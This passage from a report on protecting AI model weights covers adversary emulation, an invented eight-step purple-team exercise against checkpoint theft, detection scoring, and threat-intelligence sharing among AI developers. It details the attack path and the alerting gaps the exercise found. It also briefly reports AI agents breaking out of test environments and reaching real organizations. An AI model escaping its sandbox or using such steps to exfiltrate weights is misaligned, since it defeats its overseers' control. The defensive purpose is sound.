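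INFORM replaced M3TID in January 2026. Cunningham and Valenzuela (2026), in *From Insight to Impact*, explain that the old scoring gave too little weight to the more important practices. For example, tracking attackers' behavior is more useful than tracking their internet addresses, which they can change quickly. INFORM therefore gives more points for practices judged more significant. It also has more components, including seven for threat intelligence and ten for defensive measures. Some components measure how fast information moves between teams.

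Each dimension's score is the percentage of its available points that the company earns. MITRE CTID's *Measure Threat Informed Defense* gives the weights for the total:

total = (0.35 × threat intelligence) + (0.40 × defensive measures) + (0.25 × testing and evaluation)

If the example developer had invented scores of 70% for intelligence, 60% for defenses and 20% for testing, its total would be 53.5%. The web tool also rates each component and dimension from level 1 ("initial") to level 5 ("optimized"). It produces a summary for executives and a chart of possible improvements by impact and complexity. It can also compare the result with up to four earlier ones.

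A high total score is weak evidence that a company could stop an attack. A company with full marks for intelligence and defenses but none for testing would score 75%. Companies also score themselves. MITRE CTID's *MITRE INFORM* describes a self-assessment in which users check boxes for the practices they have in place, including those that outside suppliers provide.

Some of the practices are also too general for an AI developer. MITRE CTID's *Defensive Measures* includes storing logs for at least 90 days, but Linwei Ding's first uploads were 19 months old when Google found them. It also includes labeling rules with frameworks. That would presumably cover ATT&CK tags, which are the least demanding test of coverage in the example. None of its ten components deals specifically with model weights.

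The center calls the scoring formula "best engineering judgment" and encourages organizations to adapt it. MITRE CTID's *Conclusion* describes the model as a hypothesis to revise as evidence comes in. Apurva Virkud, the first author of the product study, is on the project team. INFORM is probably most useful for finding neglected practices and following one company over time. Comparing two developers' totals would mean little, because each may have adapted the formula and interpreted the questions differently.

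### What an outside reviewer should ask for

A customer, auditor or government reviewer shouldn't accept a coverage percentage or a colored matrix on its own.

| Evidence | Why the reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| The list of techniques, its ATT&CK version, the exclusions and the definition of coverage | The developer can raise its score by changing any of these |
| The full record for techniques that the reviewer selects | The developer might otherwise show only its best rows |
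| The rules themselves, with their exceptions and the systems they monitor | A tag doesn't reveal that a rule ignores machine roles |
| Logs and alerts from the latest tests, including failed ones | They distinguish a working rule from one that merely exists |
| Separate results for prevention and detection | A combined score can hide a block that nobody monitors |
| Scores before and after the last ATT&CK update, for the same rules | They separate changes in the catalog from changes in the defense |

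The reviewer should also ask how many implementations of each technique the testers tried. MITRE CTID's *Test & Evaluation* reserves its highest level of test execution for programs that try several implementations, including evasive ones. For the techniques closest to the model weights, the reviewer should ask to watch a test rather than rely on a report.

A developer has good reason to be careful with this evidence, because a list of undetected techniques would help an attacker plan a theft. Reviewers can inspect the detailed records on the developer's premises and take away only their conclusions. If the developer refuses this too, reviewers should treat its coverage figure as unverified.

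## Testing the controls with adversary emulation

Each test in the example developer's coverage record tried one technique on its own. An attacker would use the techniques in sequence, which can cause problems that separate tests miss. For instance, an analyst may still be working on the alert from step 3 when the alert from step 7 arrives. Adversary emulation reproduces the known behavior of a particular attacker, often over a whole intrusion.

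### Four kinds of test

| Test | Question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single-technique test | Does this control block or reveal this action? | It leaves out how actions combine |
| Full emulation of a named group | Would the defenses stop or reveal this group if it behaved as it has before? | The public record of the group may be incomplete |
| Open-ended red teaming | Can skilled attackers reach the target by any route, and does anyone notice? | The result depends on the team and is hard to repeat |
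| Purple-team exercise | At which step did a defense fail, and what would fix it? | The defenders expect the attack, so their response times are a best case |

Purple-team exercises can test single techniques or follow a full emulation plan. Tan (2025), who leads adversary emulation work, recommends that new teams pick a few techniques, test each one separately, and then fix detection or prevention.

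Tests of single techniques don't measure whether analysts recognize a series of steps as one intrusion and respond to it. CISA's red teams reached domain-level compromise, which usually means control over a network's accounts, at two critical infrastructure organizations. Only one organization's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026).

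### Building an emulation plan

An emulation plan is the main document that testers follow. In MITRE's *Scattered Spider Emulation Plans*, each step comes with commands, ATT&CK techniques and the reports behind it. A developer can write its own plan in four stages:

1. Choose a group from those it has already ranked as relevant.
2. Put the group's techniques in order. ATT&CK's group pages don't give a sequence, so the analyst has to return to the original incident reports.
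3. Fill in the steps that the reports omit.
4. Set success criteria before the test.

The third stage requires some guesswork. Suppose the reports describe how a group signed in with a stolen cloud account and later copied data from storage, but not how it found the right bucket. The testers have to find the bucket too, so the analyst might add Cloud Storage Object Discovery (T1619) and mark it as inferred. If the defenders miss this technique, the developer has found a gap in its defenses, but the result isn't evidence about the group.

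The success criteria should state what counts as a block, which alert should appear, and how quickly someone must respond. In *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, Trifiletti describes how MITRE's detection engineers go through the attacker's traces from start to finish to establish what a defender should detect and how to reduce false alarms.

The example developer can base its emulation plan on Scattered Spider, but it has to add the container steps from its own analysis of the cluster. Because the plan is a composite, a good result would not show that the developer could withstand Scattered Spider.

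### MITRE's library and tools

The Adversary Emulation Library offers free plans with source code and commands, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense. Some will be irrelevant to an AI developer. The Center's *Threat-Informed Defense Adoption Handbook* (2021) describes a plan for FIN6, a criminal group that steals payment card data from sales terminals. Another plan covers menuPass, which is closer to the OC4 threat. The group has links to China's Ministry of State Security and attacked companies that manage other organizations' IT. The library also has micro emulation plans, which are short, automated and limited to common threats.

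MITRE's *Scenario Overview*, written for a product test in 2025, is probably the closest public match to the example path. Its attacker captures a session through a fake sign-in page, registers a second sign-in method, explores the company's cloud account, creates a new cloud user, collects stored credentials, moves to other machines and copies data to outside storage. The scenario has no container escape, and its attacker wants code and documents. A developer could reuse the cloud steps and write the cluster steps itself.

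**Attack Flow** represents an intrusion as a diagram of connected actions, conditions and decision points. Unlike a plain list, the diagram for the example path could show that an intruder can skip from step 3 to step 7 if a researcher's account can read the checkpoint. Version 4, released in July 2026, can use AI to draft a diagram from a PDF, a web page or text, but analysts should check the draft against the source (Cunningham and Robbins, 2026, *Attack Flow*). Users can also tag each action, for instance to record whether anyone detected it.

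**The Technique Inference Engine**, included in version 4, is a machine-learning model that suggests techniques likely to occur with those the analyst has entered. To train it, Turner, Carenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Technique Inference Engine*, compiled what they believed was the largest available collection of labeled threat reports. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024) recommends the engine for filling gaps in incident reports and making emulation plans more complete. But because the model learned from threat reports, it has little basis for suggesting steps they rarely mention. Analysts should mark its suggestions, too, as inferred.

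**Caldera**, which began at MITRE and is now presented on its site as Apache Caldera, can run a plan automatically. According to Apache Caldera's *A Scalable, Automated Adversary Emulation Platform*, a security team builds an attacker profile and launches it in a network. MITRE's *Caldera* explains that a central server directs the test and that plugins add agents (programs that carry out the server's commands on the test machines), reports and collections of techniques. Automation lets a developer repeat the same test after every change to its systems. It also creates a risk, because anyone who takes over the server can command every machine that runs an agent.

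The Center for Threat-Informed Defense also planned Caldera plugins for its prompt-injection tests, which don't cover theft from storage.

### A purple-team exercise for the example path

The example developer runs its exercise after fixing several faults in its coverage record. It has turned on the cluster's audit log, removed the exception for machine roles, and written or rewritten the rules for steps 1, 2 and 6. All details and results of the exercise are invented.

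The target is a 2 TB dummy checkpoint made of random numbers in the right format. It is full size because the earlier test of step 8 used a file too small to trigger the alert. The dummy has its own bucket, and the developer generates that bucket's permissions from the same configuration as the real one's, because otherwise a good result would be weak evidence that the real checkpoint is protected. The dummy is also separate from the decoy checkpoint, because the decoy's alert could hide the failure of an ordinary rule.

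Before each step, the testers announce the action and the defenders name the log entry and alert they expect. The testers then act, and both sides compare the result with what the defenders expected. If a control blocks the action, a coordinator records the block and gives the testers the access they would have gained. Without this rule, the exercise would end at the package mirror and leave seven steps untested.

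Response time is the time from the action until an analyst suspends the account or isolates the machine. The target is 20 minutes, because an attacker could transfer a reduced 200 GB copy of the model out in 27 minutes at 1 Gbit/s.

| Step | Action | Expected log | Expected alert | Response time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. T1195.001 | Install a harmless package that contacts the testers' server | Package installs and connections on the laptop | New package contacts an unfamiliar server | 14 min | Mirror withheld the package; alert after the coordinator released it |
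| 2. T1552.001 | Have the package read a file that holds a test credential | File access on the Mac | Unexpected program reads a credential file | None | **Failure:** no alert |
| 3. T1078.004 | Sign in as a test researcher from an unknown device | Sign-in log | Sign-in from an unregistered device | 9 min | Blocked, with alert |
| 4. T1613 | List what runs in every project | Cluster audit log | One account looks through many unfamiliar namespaces | 17 min | Mostly refused, with alert |
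| 5. T1611 | Request a privileged pod, then escape from one on a spare node | Cluster audit log; processes on the node | Container process runs on the host | 6 min | Request rejected; alert on the spare node |
| 6. T1552.005 | Obtain the node's credentials and list buckets with them | Cloud audit log | Machine role lists buckets | 12 min | Credentials obtained; alert when the testers used them |
| 7. T1530 | Try to read the dummy with the machine role, then read it with a temporary identity | Storage access log | Unfamiliar identity tries to read a checkpoint | 8 min | Machine role blocked; alerts for both attempts |
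| 8. T1537 | Copy the dummy to an unlisted account that the security team controls | Record of copies between accounts | Large transfer to an unlisted account | 95 min | Blocked at first; **failure:** late alert with the block lifted |

In step 2, the rule looked for Python and similar programs, which earlier package attacks had used. The testers' package started a different program that comes with macOS, so the rule did not detect it. The developer therefore changes the rule to trigger an alert when any program outside a short approved list accesses the file. Researchers' own scripts will also trigger it, so the team first runs the rule for two weeks without calling anyone and uses the results to complete the list.

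In step 8, the developer's block on copies to unlisted accounts worked. The coordinator then lifted it only for the dummy's bucket, to test whether the alert would work if the block failed. Records of copies reached the monitoring system only once an hour, and the alert rule also ran hourly. By the time an analyst stopped the transfer, about 710 GB would have left at 1 Gbit/s, more than three reduced copies. The developer now sends the records as they occur and runs the rule every five minutes. The alert also suspends the identity automatically, since no legitimate job copies a checkpoint to an unlisted account.

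The testers then repeat both steps with a different program in step 2 and a slower transfer in step 8, because a rule adjusted to one test may detect only that test. A few months later, the developer should repeat the path without warning most of the defenders, because people respond faster when they are expecting an alert.

### Results from MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations

ATT&CK Evaluations are MITRE's public tests of commercial security products. In December 2025, MITRE (2025) released the first round to emulate an attack on cloud infrastructure. Eleven vendors took part. One scenario emulated Scattered Spider's abuse of identities and cloud services, and the other emulated Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group.

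MITRE publishes results without scores or rankings, so every percentage depends on the counting rule of whoever calculated it. IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR* counted only alerts that needed no configuration change and fell in the two highest grades, which identify the attacker's goal and technique.

| Scenario | Attack steps | Median product |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered Spider | 62 | 21 (34%) |
| Mustang Panda | 28 | 19 (68%) |
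| Both | 90 | 33 (37%) |

Three products detected 89 or 90 steps without a false alarm, while the weakest detected ten. One product detected 23 of the 28 steps in the Mustang Panda scenario and none in the cloud scenario. The example developer should pay most attention to the cloud results, because the attack path it faces depends on stolen identities.

Other accounts of the same round give much higher figures. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) reported that several vendors claimed 100% in particular categories. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025) put the average at almost 100%. That average is hard to reconcile with the strict count unless it includes weaker detections or relies on vendors' claims.

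Some of the difficulties in this round would also affect an AI developer. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* found that many products had a blind spot for devices without the company's security software. MITRE also dropped a test in which the attacker changed which identity providers the company trusted, because the change was too hard to distinguish from legitimate administration.

Even a strict count probably overstates how a product would perform against an unknown attacker. Vendors learn the group's name months ahead and can configure their products for it. MITRE points out that vendors don't know which techniques the test will include. This limits their preparation, but they can still study everything public about the group. IT-Administrator notes that the laboratory also lacks the old systems and accumulated exceptions of a real company network.

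Even a small change of method can defeat a product. Picus Security ran more than 338 million attack simulations in customers' networks in the first half of 2026. According to Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026), defenses blocked Mimikatz, a credential-theft tool, 94% of the time when it used its best-known method. They blocked it 17% of the time when it read other areas of memory and 3% when it read the Windows registry. Picus sells this kind of testing, so the figures are not independent. If attackers used the three methods equally often, the average would be

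(94 + 17 + 3) / 3 = 38%

A test of only the best-known method would show that the defenders block it 94% of the time, but an attacker who knew which method they watched could choose the one they block 3% of the time. The example developer's testers should therefore keep some variations secret from the people who write the detection rules.

The evaluations also cover less of the market than they once did. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports 30 participants in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, when Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew. Palo Alto Networks has joined a new program from the British company SE Labs, which follows complete attacks and is expected to publish results in January 2027.

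### What AI developers have published

AI developers have published very little about red-teaming their own infrastructure. When they write about red teaming, they usually mean trying to make a model misbehave, which doesn't test who can read a checkpoint. OpenAI's notice about the TanStack infection and Hugging Face's account of its July breach describe real intrusions, but they don't substitute for the results of a planned test. Outsiders therefore have almost no basis for judging how often developers test whether an attacker could reach their weights, or how often the testers succeed.

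### Safety rules

The terms of MITRE's *Scattered Spider* (2025) scenario require prior, explicit authorization. The example developer's authorization should name the systems, dates and people involved. Because the developer rents its cluster, it should also check the cloud provider's rules on testing.

The network should let test machines reach only the systems listed in the written scope, because the scope alone doesn't stop a mistyped address or an automated tool that follows a link. The testers should confirm before the test that other connections fail. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under test had reached real organizations because their environments were misconfigured.

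Testing in a separate laboratory is safer than testing on the live network. *Infrastructure for ATT&CK Evaluations* describes the laboratory MITRE built for its 2025 round, with different domains for detection and protection tests. But a laboratory won't contain the forgotten exceptions that let real attackers into the live network. The example developer therefore tests the container escape on a spare node and the other steps on live systems with test accounts.

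Anyone involved can stop the exercise, and the testers must stop if:

- a test identity touches a system outside the scope;
- a training job slows down or fails;
- the defenders see activity that the testers can't explain, which may be a real intruder;
- the testers lose contact with one of their agents.

The coordinator needs a way to revoke every test identity at once, and should try it before the exercise begins.

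No test uses production weights. The developer explicitly denies test identities access to the buckets that hold production checkpoints, and two people must approve any change to that rule. If a red team finds a route to a production checkpoint, it can prove this by reading a harmless file stored beside the checkpoint. Taking the weights as proof would create another copy to protect, perhaps on a tester's laptop.

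Afterward, the developer removes the agents, the test accounts and every temporary exception. Leaving the block from step 8 lifted would be especially useful to a real attacker. The coordinator checks the cleanup by repeating the blocked actions from steps 5 and 8 and confirming that the systems block them again.

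## Sharing threat intelligence between AI developers

In the purple-team exercise, the example developer learned that its alert on credential files missed a program that comes with macOS. Other developers whose researchers use Macs may have the same gap, and a warning from a rival could help them learn about it before an intruder exploits it.

Suppose one campaign reaches six developers, and each has a 20% chance of noticing it (invented figures). If they notice independently and tell each other at once, the chance that any one of them learns of the attack rises from 20% to

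1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74%

The gain is smaller if all six developers use the same monitoring product, because they will tend to miss the same things. It is also smaller if the attacker uses new tools and servers for each victim.

### What one developer can tell another

The lifetimes in this table are rough judgments.

| What the developer shares | Example | How long it stays useful | What it reveals about the victim |
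|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Hash (digital fingerprint) of a tampered package; the domain it contacts | Days or weeks for blocking; years for searching old logs | Little beyond the fact that the package reached the company |
| Technique | Theft of credentials from files on Macs (T1552.001) | Years | The kind of systems it runs |
| Attack sequence | All eight steps, with times | Until the attacker or the common systems change | How its systems connect, and how far the attacker got |
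| Failed control | An alert on copied checkpoints that arrived after 95 minutes | As long as other companies have the same fault | A weakness that a second attacker could use |

An attacker can change a file's hash by altering one byte and register a new domain for a few dollars. Indicators such as hashes and domains still help against attackers who reuse tools or infrastructure, as those who targeted Lockheed Martin did in 2009. Old indicators also let a company check whether it was breached in the past.

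Details of a failed control are probably the most useful information for another defender and the most dangerous to disclose. The example developer should therefore share indicators within hours but describe the failed control only after fixing it.

### A STIX report on the example intrusion

STIX 2.1 is a standard format for threat information that software can read. A report consists of separate objects, each with a type, a unique identifier and a creation time. Suppose that someone has carried out the eight-step attack on the example developer. Its report could contain these objects (the details are invented):

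- **Campaign:** the intrusion as a whole, with a name and the dates of the first and last known activity.
- **Attack pattern:** one object for each of the eight techniques, with the ATT&CK identifier as an external reference.
- **Indicator:** a pattern that software can search for, here `[domain-name:value = 'metrics.example']`, with a start date and an expiry date 30 days later.
- **Sighting:** a record that somebody saw the indicator, here three times in two days. The developer can leave out where.
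- **Course of action:** advice to withhold new package versions for three days.

Relationship objects link the campaign to each attack pattern it *uses*, the indicator to the campaign it *indicates*, and the course of action to T1195.001, which it *mitigates*. A sighting is a separate type of relationship object that points to the indicator.

A second developer imports the report and searches its network logs for the domain. If it finds a match, it can send back a sighting that points to the same indicator. The group then knows that the campaign has reached two companies, even though the second hasn't written a report.

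Software can act on the indicator automatically, but a course of action in STIX 2.1 is essentially text, so an engineer has to read it and decide what to do. Basic STIX relationships also don't record the order of the eight techniques. Attack Flow, the diagram format that testers use for emulation plans, extends STIX to record that order.

TAXII 2.1 is the usual way to move STIX objects between companies. It sends them encrypted over HTTPS. A server keeps the objects in collections, and each member's software periodically downloads those added since its last request. Members with write permission can add objects. The operator can keep one collection for indicators and a more restricted one for attack sequences. A server holding reports of which controls failed at several AI developers would itself be worth attacking, so it may be safer to share those reports in meetings.

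The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) tells recipients how far they may pass something on. Version 2.0 has four colors and one stricter variant:

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals to whom the sender gives it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need it |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organization who need it |
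| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

STIX lets the sender mark each object separately. The example developer could mark the indicator GREEN and the attack sequence AMBER+STRICT, then explain the failed control under RED in a call. STIX 2.1's built-in labels come from an older version of TLP that lacks AMBER+STRICT, so sender and recipient need to agree on an extension. TLP is only a convention, so a label doesn't stop anyone from forwarding a file, and violating the label's restrictions has legal consequences only if a contract provides for them.

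### What ATT&CK identifiers preserve and lose

MITRE publishes ATT&CK in STIX, so a recipient's software can link T1530 in a report to the catalog's entry, mitigations and detection strategy. Developers can also use the identifiers to count how many of them report each technique. If four of six developers report T1552.001 in one quarter and none reports T1611, those counts give all six a better basis for their prevalence scores than data on intrusions at banks.

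An ATT&CK technique identifier doesn't specify the procedure, so two reports of T1530 may describe attacks that need different alerts. It also doesn't record whether the attempt succeeded or which control was in place. Analysts don't always choose the same technique for the same event, and identifiers change between versions, so a report should state its ATT&CK version and describe the procedure in a sentence or two.

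### Existing channels

The most developed channel is a private, voluntary agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities of frontier AI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six companies in the pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Recipients may use the information for only nine purposes, such as threat detection and safety research.

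The "threats" category includes attack vectors and indicators from attempts to gain unauthorized access to models. Theft of a checkpoint should qualify, but an infected laptop with no clear link to a model might not, because the agreement is designed to leave general security matters to other channels.

Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards) and safety protocols. The forum claims "concrete safety and security improvements", but it doesn't give the number of reports or describe any intrusion that a member stopped. The blog post *Frontier Model Forum* relays an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use the forum to share ways of detecting distillation (training a rival model on their models'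 answers). That would be a specific use, but the source is secondhand and distillation doesn't require a break-in.

MITRE opened its AI Incident Sharing initiative in 2024. Organizations submit incidents involving AI systems, and MITRE shares anonymized versions with trusted contributors. The initiative is part of ATLAS, so it is better suited to reporting attacks on models than to reporting file theft. Anonymity protects contributors but makes it hard for outsiders to judge the initiative's use.

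Government channels are less settled. In January 2025, CISA released a playbook for its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which brings together federal agencies, companies and international partners. According to CISA (2025), the playbook explains how partners can voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and what the agency does with the reports. The announcement is not evidence that AI developers use this process.

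The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), the kind of body through which banks and hospitals already exchange warnings. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Department of Homeland Security, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director were to establish it. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported in February that the "AI-ISAC" was still the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue", with no known completion date, so it had no members or results to assess. The information technology sector's existing center, IT-ISAC, argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for using existing centers instead. That would save time, and those centers already handle most steps of the example path, which are ordinary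 intrusion techniques.

Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes Gold Eagle, a newer federal clearinghouse, as a way to check, prioritize and fix software flaws that AI models discover. AI developers can take part voluntarily. Gold Eagle could speed up a patch for the container software in step 5, but it isn't designed to collect accounts of intrusions.

Direct publication reaches everyone, including developers outside these groups. It also has the clearest evidence of use, since Elastic checked its detection rules against the published account of the Hugging Face intrusion. But publication can come late. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that AI companies often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months afterward, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. At that meeting, on November 12, 2026, officials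 discussed national standards for AI developers to report incidents and share cybersecurity information. CISA isn't part of the task force, and *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it.

### Antitrust and liability

Competing companies can get into legal trouble by exchanging information privately. A September 2026 lawsuit claims that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally coordinated to slow AI development, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Lawyers aware of the case may advise against any new exchange between these companies.

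But the suit concerns the pace of development, and a file hash has no bearing on that. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that in 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They distinguished this information from prices, output, customers and strategic plans. An attack sequence could include the second kind of information if it gave the size of a cluster or the schedule of a training run, so the developer should remove those details.

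Current antitrust officials doubt that AI companies need a special exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern, and the department can review a collaboration in advance.

For now, developers can also rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015, distinct from the agency CISA), which allows companies to share threat indicators and defensive measures with each other and the government. According to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), the law provides an antitrust exemption, protects attorney-client privilege, keeps business information given to the government confidential, and takes precedence over state law. It also shields companies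 from liability for monitoring their networks, but not for operating defensive measures, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025). Sharing a domain name from an attack clearly fits the law's purpose, but sharing a finding that a model has a dangerous capability, which the forum's agreement also covers, may not.

Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that the law lapsed during the government shutdown in the fall of 2025 and again early in 2026. The latest extension runs to December 11, 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House's defense bill would renew the law through 2035, but that the Senate had not begun debating its own version. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long-term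 renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Government funding expires on the same day as the law, and CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported on November 30 that lawmakers had not agreed on how to proceed.

A developer should prepare for a lapse by writing confidentiality, permitted uses and antitrust limits into its sharing contracts. These contracts can't replace the statutory exemption or bind an outside plaintiff, so lawyers may still narrow what the company shares. A new federal council for infrastructure companies may not provide that protection either, because its charter omits the liability protections the previous council offered, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

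### Rivals, foreign companies and late reports

A rival could use a report of a failed control to win customers or poach worried researchers. Removing the sender's name protects the sender less in a small group. In a group of six, each recipient knows the report came from one of five other companies. If only two of those use the cloud provider it mentions, a guess between them is right half the time. A trusted coordinator can remove such details or combine several reports. Limiting how recipients may use reports, as the forum does with its nine permitted uses, also helps, although a breach would be hard to prove.

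A group limited to American companies would leave out foreign developers that face the same attackers and may notice them first. The campaign that infected two OpenAI laptops in May 2026, for example, also compromised a package from Mistral, a French developer. But a US statute doesn't protect a company from claims under foreign law, and some American developers would refuse to describe their weaknesses to Chinese competitors they accuse of copying their models. The group can send indicators to any developer that might be a target, and share attack sequences and details of failed controls only with a smaller set of members.

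Speed matters most when sharing indicators. In March 2026, PyPI quarantined the malicious LiteLLM releases 2 hours and 32 minutes after the attackers uploaded them. In such a case, a report delayed a day by legal review can't prevent any installations, but recipients can still use it to identify which laptops to check and which credentials to revoke.

The developer could approve certain kinds of report in advance, so that the analyst on duty can send hashes and domains without asking anyone. It can send the full sequence later, when investigators understand it. Fast reports contain more mistakes, as LiteLLM's early statements did. STIX lets the sender attach a confidence level and later revoke an object, but a recipient that has already blocked the domain has to process the correction. The forum warns that deadlines for mandatory incident reports are often set as if the root-cause analysis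 were already finished. It also advises against making voluntary sharing trigger a duty to report, because companies would then share less.

### Evidence from older sharing programs

The volume of shared threat intelligence is easier to measure than its effect. According to WilmerHale, the Department of Homeland Security shared 300,000 indicators and defensive measures with companies in 2017 and 12 million in 2020. The 2020 total is about 33,000 a day, far more than analysts could read, and it doesn't show how many stopped an attack. Wiley Rein credits the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that broke into US telephone networks. However, the firm advises companies that benefit from the law, and it doesn't compare the response with what would have happened without the law.

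When the US threat data sharing law lapsed in 2025, the effect on actual sharing appeared limited, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. But companies may have expected Congress to restore the law's protections, which it did, so their behavior during a short lapse is weak evidence of how they would respond to a permanent one.

Finance has one of the oldest sector bodies for sharing threat intelligence, FS-ISAC, founded in 1999. In September 2012, attackers flooded the websites of Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase with traffic, and FS-ISAC raised its threat level for the sector to "high". The next week, similar floods disrupted the sites of Wells Fargo, U.S. Bank and PNC. The warning came before these later attacks, but a bank also needed enough capacity to absorb the traffic. Shared details may have shortened the later outages, but this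 can't be confirmed without a comparison group of unwarned banks.

An AI developer can collect better evidence by recording what happens to each report it receives. Suppose the example developer receives 400 indicators in a year, finds six in its logs, and traces one to a real intrusion (invented figures). It should note whether its own alerts had already detected that intrusion and, if not, how much earlier the shared report arrived. If members pooled these records, they could see which kinds of report led to a revoked credential or a new control, and which only created more work.

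## Keeping the mapping valid when attackers change methods

Blocking a shared domain name stops working once the attacker registers another. The developer's whole mapping can go out of date in a similar way, because it is built from past attacks. How fast this happens depends on which parts of an attack are easy to change.

### The Pyramid of Pain

In February 2013 the security company Mandiant published more than 3,000 indicators with its report on APT1, a group it linked to a unit of the Chinese army. David Bianco, who worked on detecting intrusions, complained that almost nobody was using the indicators effectively. People discussed the long list of domain names but paid little attention to the data on how the group's tools behaved. In *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), he ranked indicators by how much trouble blocking them causes attackers.

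| Level, from the bottom | What the attacker has to do once defenders block it |
|---|---|
| Hash values | Change one bit of the file |
| IP addresses | Switch to another address, which some proxy services do automatically |
| Domain names | Register and host a new one, then wait up to a day or two until it works everywhere |
| Network and host artifacts, such as an oddly spelled program name in web requests | Work out which trace gave the tool away, and fix it |
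| Tools | Find or write a replacement, test it and learn to use it |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Learn new behavior |

Attackers' tools are harder to replace than they look. In slides for a talk, Bianco (2014) described a response team that kept encountering one tool for more than a year. The attackers could easily change how the tool communicated, but the signal that kept its connection alive came from an older part of the program that they never changed. Once the team could detect that signal, the attackers' other changes no longer helped them.

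Bianco puts techniques at the top because they reflect attackers' training, and retraining people is slow. But his top level also includes habits that are easy to change. One of his examples is an attacker who packs stolen data into files of exactly 650,000 bytes. A rule that looked for this size would detect a behavior, but the attacker could evade it by choosing a different size.

### What groups did after public exposure

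The day after Mandiant released its report on APT1, the group removed tools, cleared the folders where it collected stolen files and installed new backdoors, according to *Cyber Defense in a Post APT 1 World* (Essner, 2014), a Mandiant presentation. *China Expands Cyber Spying* (The Diplomat, 2014), which summarizes Mandiant's annual report, reports that APT1 and APT12, another exposed Chinese group, waited one to two months before resuming operations and needed about six months to return to their earlier pace. The new backdoors presumably preserved APT1's access in the meantime.

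APT1 replaced the indicators that Mandiant had disclosed but not those it had withheld, and a year later Essner reported no change in the group's techniques or targets. Researchers at another company, Cyber Squared, had also found little change two months after the report, according to SecurityWeek (2013).

This fits the pyramid but is weak evidence for its top level. If Bianco was right that few defenders used the behavioral data, APT1 was under little pressure to change its techniques, so the case doesn't show how hard it would have been to change them. Mandiant's accounts also conflict on how other Chinese groups reacted. Essner said they all acted in coordination after the report, but according to a 2013 update quoted in CRN's *Mandiant*, the release had not directly affected them.

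Darkhotel, a group known for attacking business travelers through hotels, is the closest example of a group changing technique. Security Affairs reported that its hotel attacks had ended while its other operations remained "highly active", including one that used a leaked exploit for Adobe Flash. The group may have had other reasons to leave the hotels. It also had other methods already, so it could drop one without retraining. How hard it is for a group to change technique therefore depends on how many techniques it already knows.

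Broader reviews suggest that attackers change frequently, though often in ways that take less effort. BAE Systems, a defense contractor, found that some early groups had gone quiet after disclosure, most had changed their infrastructure and a few had retaliated, according to Dark Reading's *Disclosure Does Little to Dissuade Cyber Spies*. A talk at the RSA Conference called public exposure "a major trigger for behavioral change". Neither result shows how often groups change techniques, because moving to a new server also counts as changed behavior.

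All such evidence probably makes techniques look more stable than they are, because analysts recognize a returning group partly by what it still does the same way. If a group changed all its methods, analysts might think it had disbanded or give it a new name. For example, the members of Operation Cleaver, which researchers exposed in 2014, are thought to have reappeared a year later as OilRig, according to TechRadar's *What happens when we unmask the hackers?*.

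### Scoring an analytic by the effort needed to evade it

Summiting the Pyramid, a project of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, applies Bianco's idea to individual detection rules. It scores each thing a rule looks for on five levels:

1. Values that are trivial to change, such as hashes, addresses and file names.
2. Features of a tool that the attacker brings.
3. Features of a tool that was already on the system, which the attacker can't modify as easily.
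4. Behavior that some ways of carrying out the technique require.
5. Behavior that every way of carrying it out requires.

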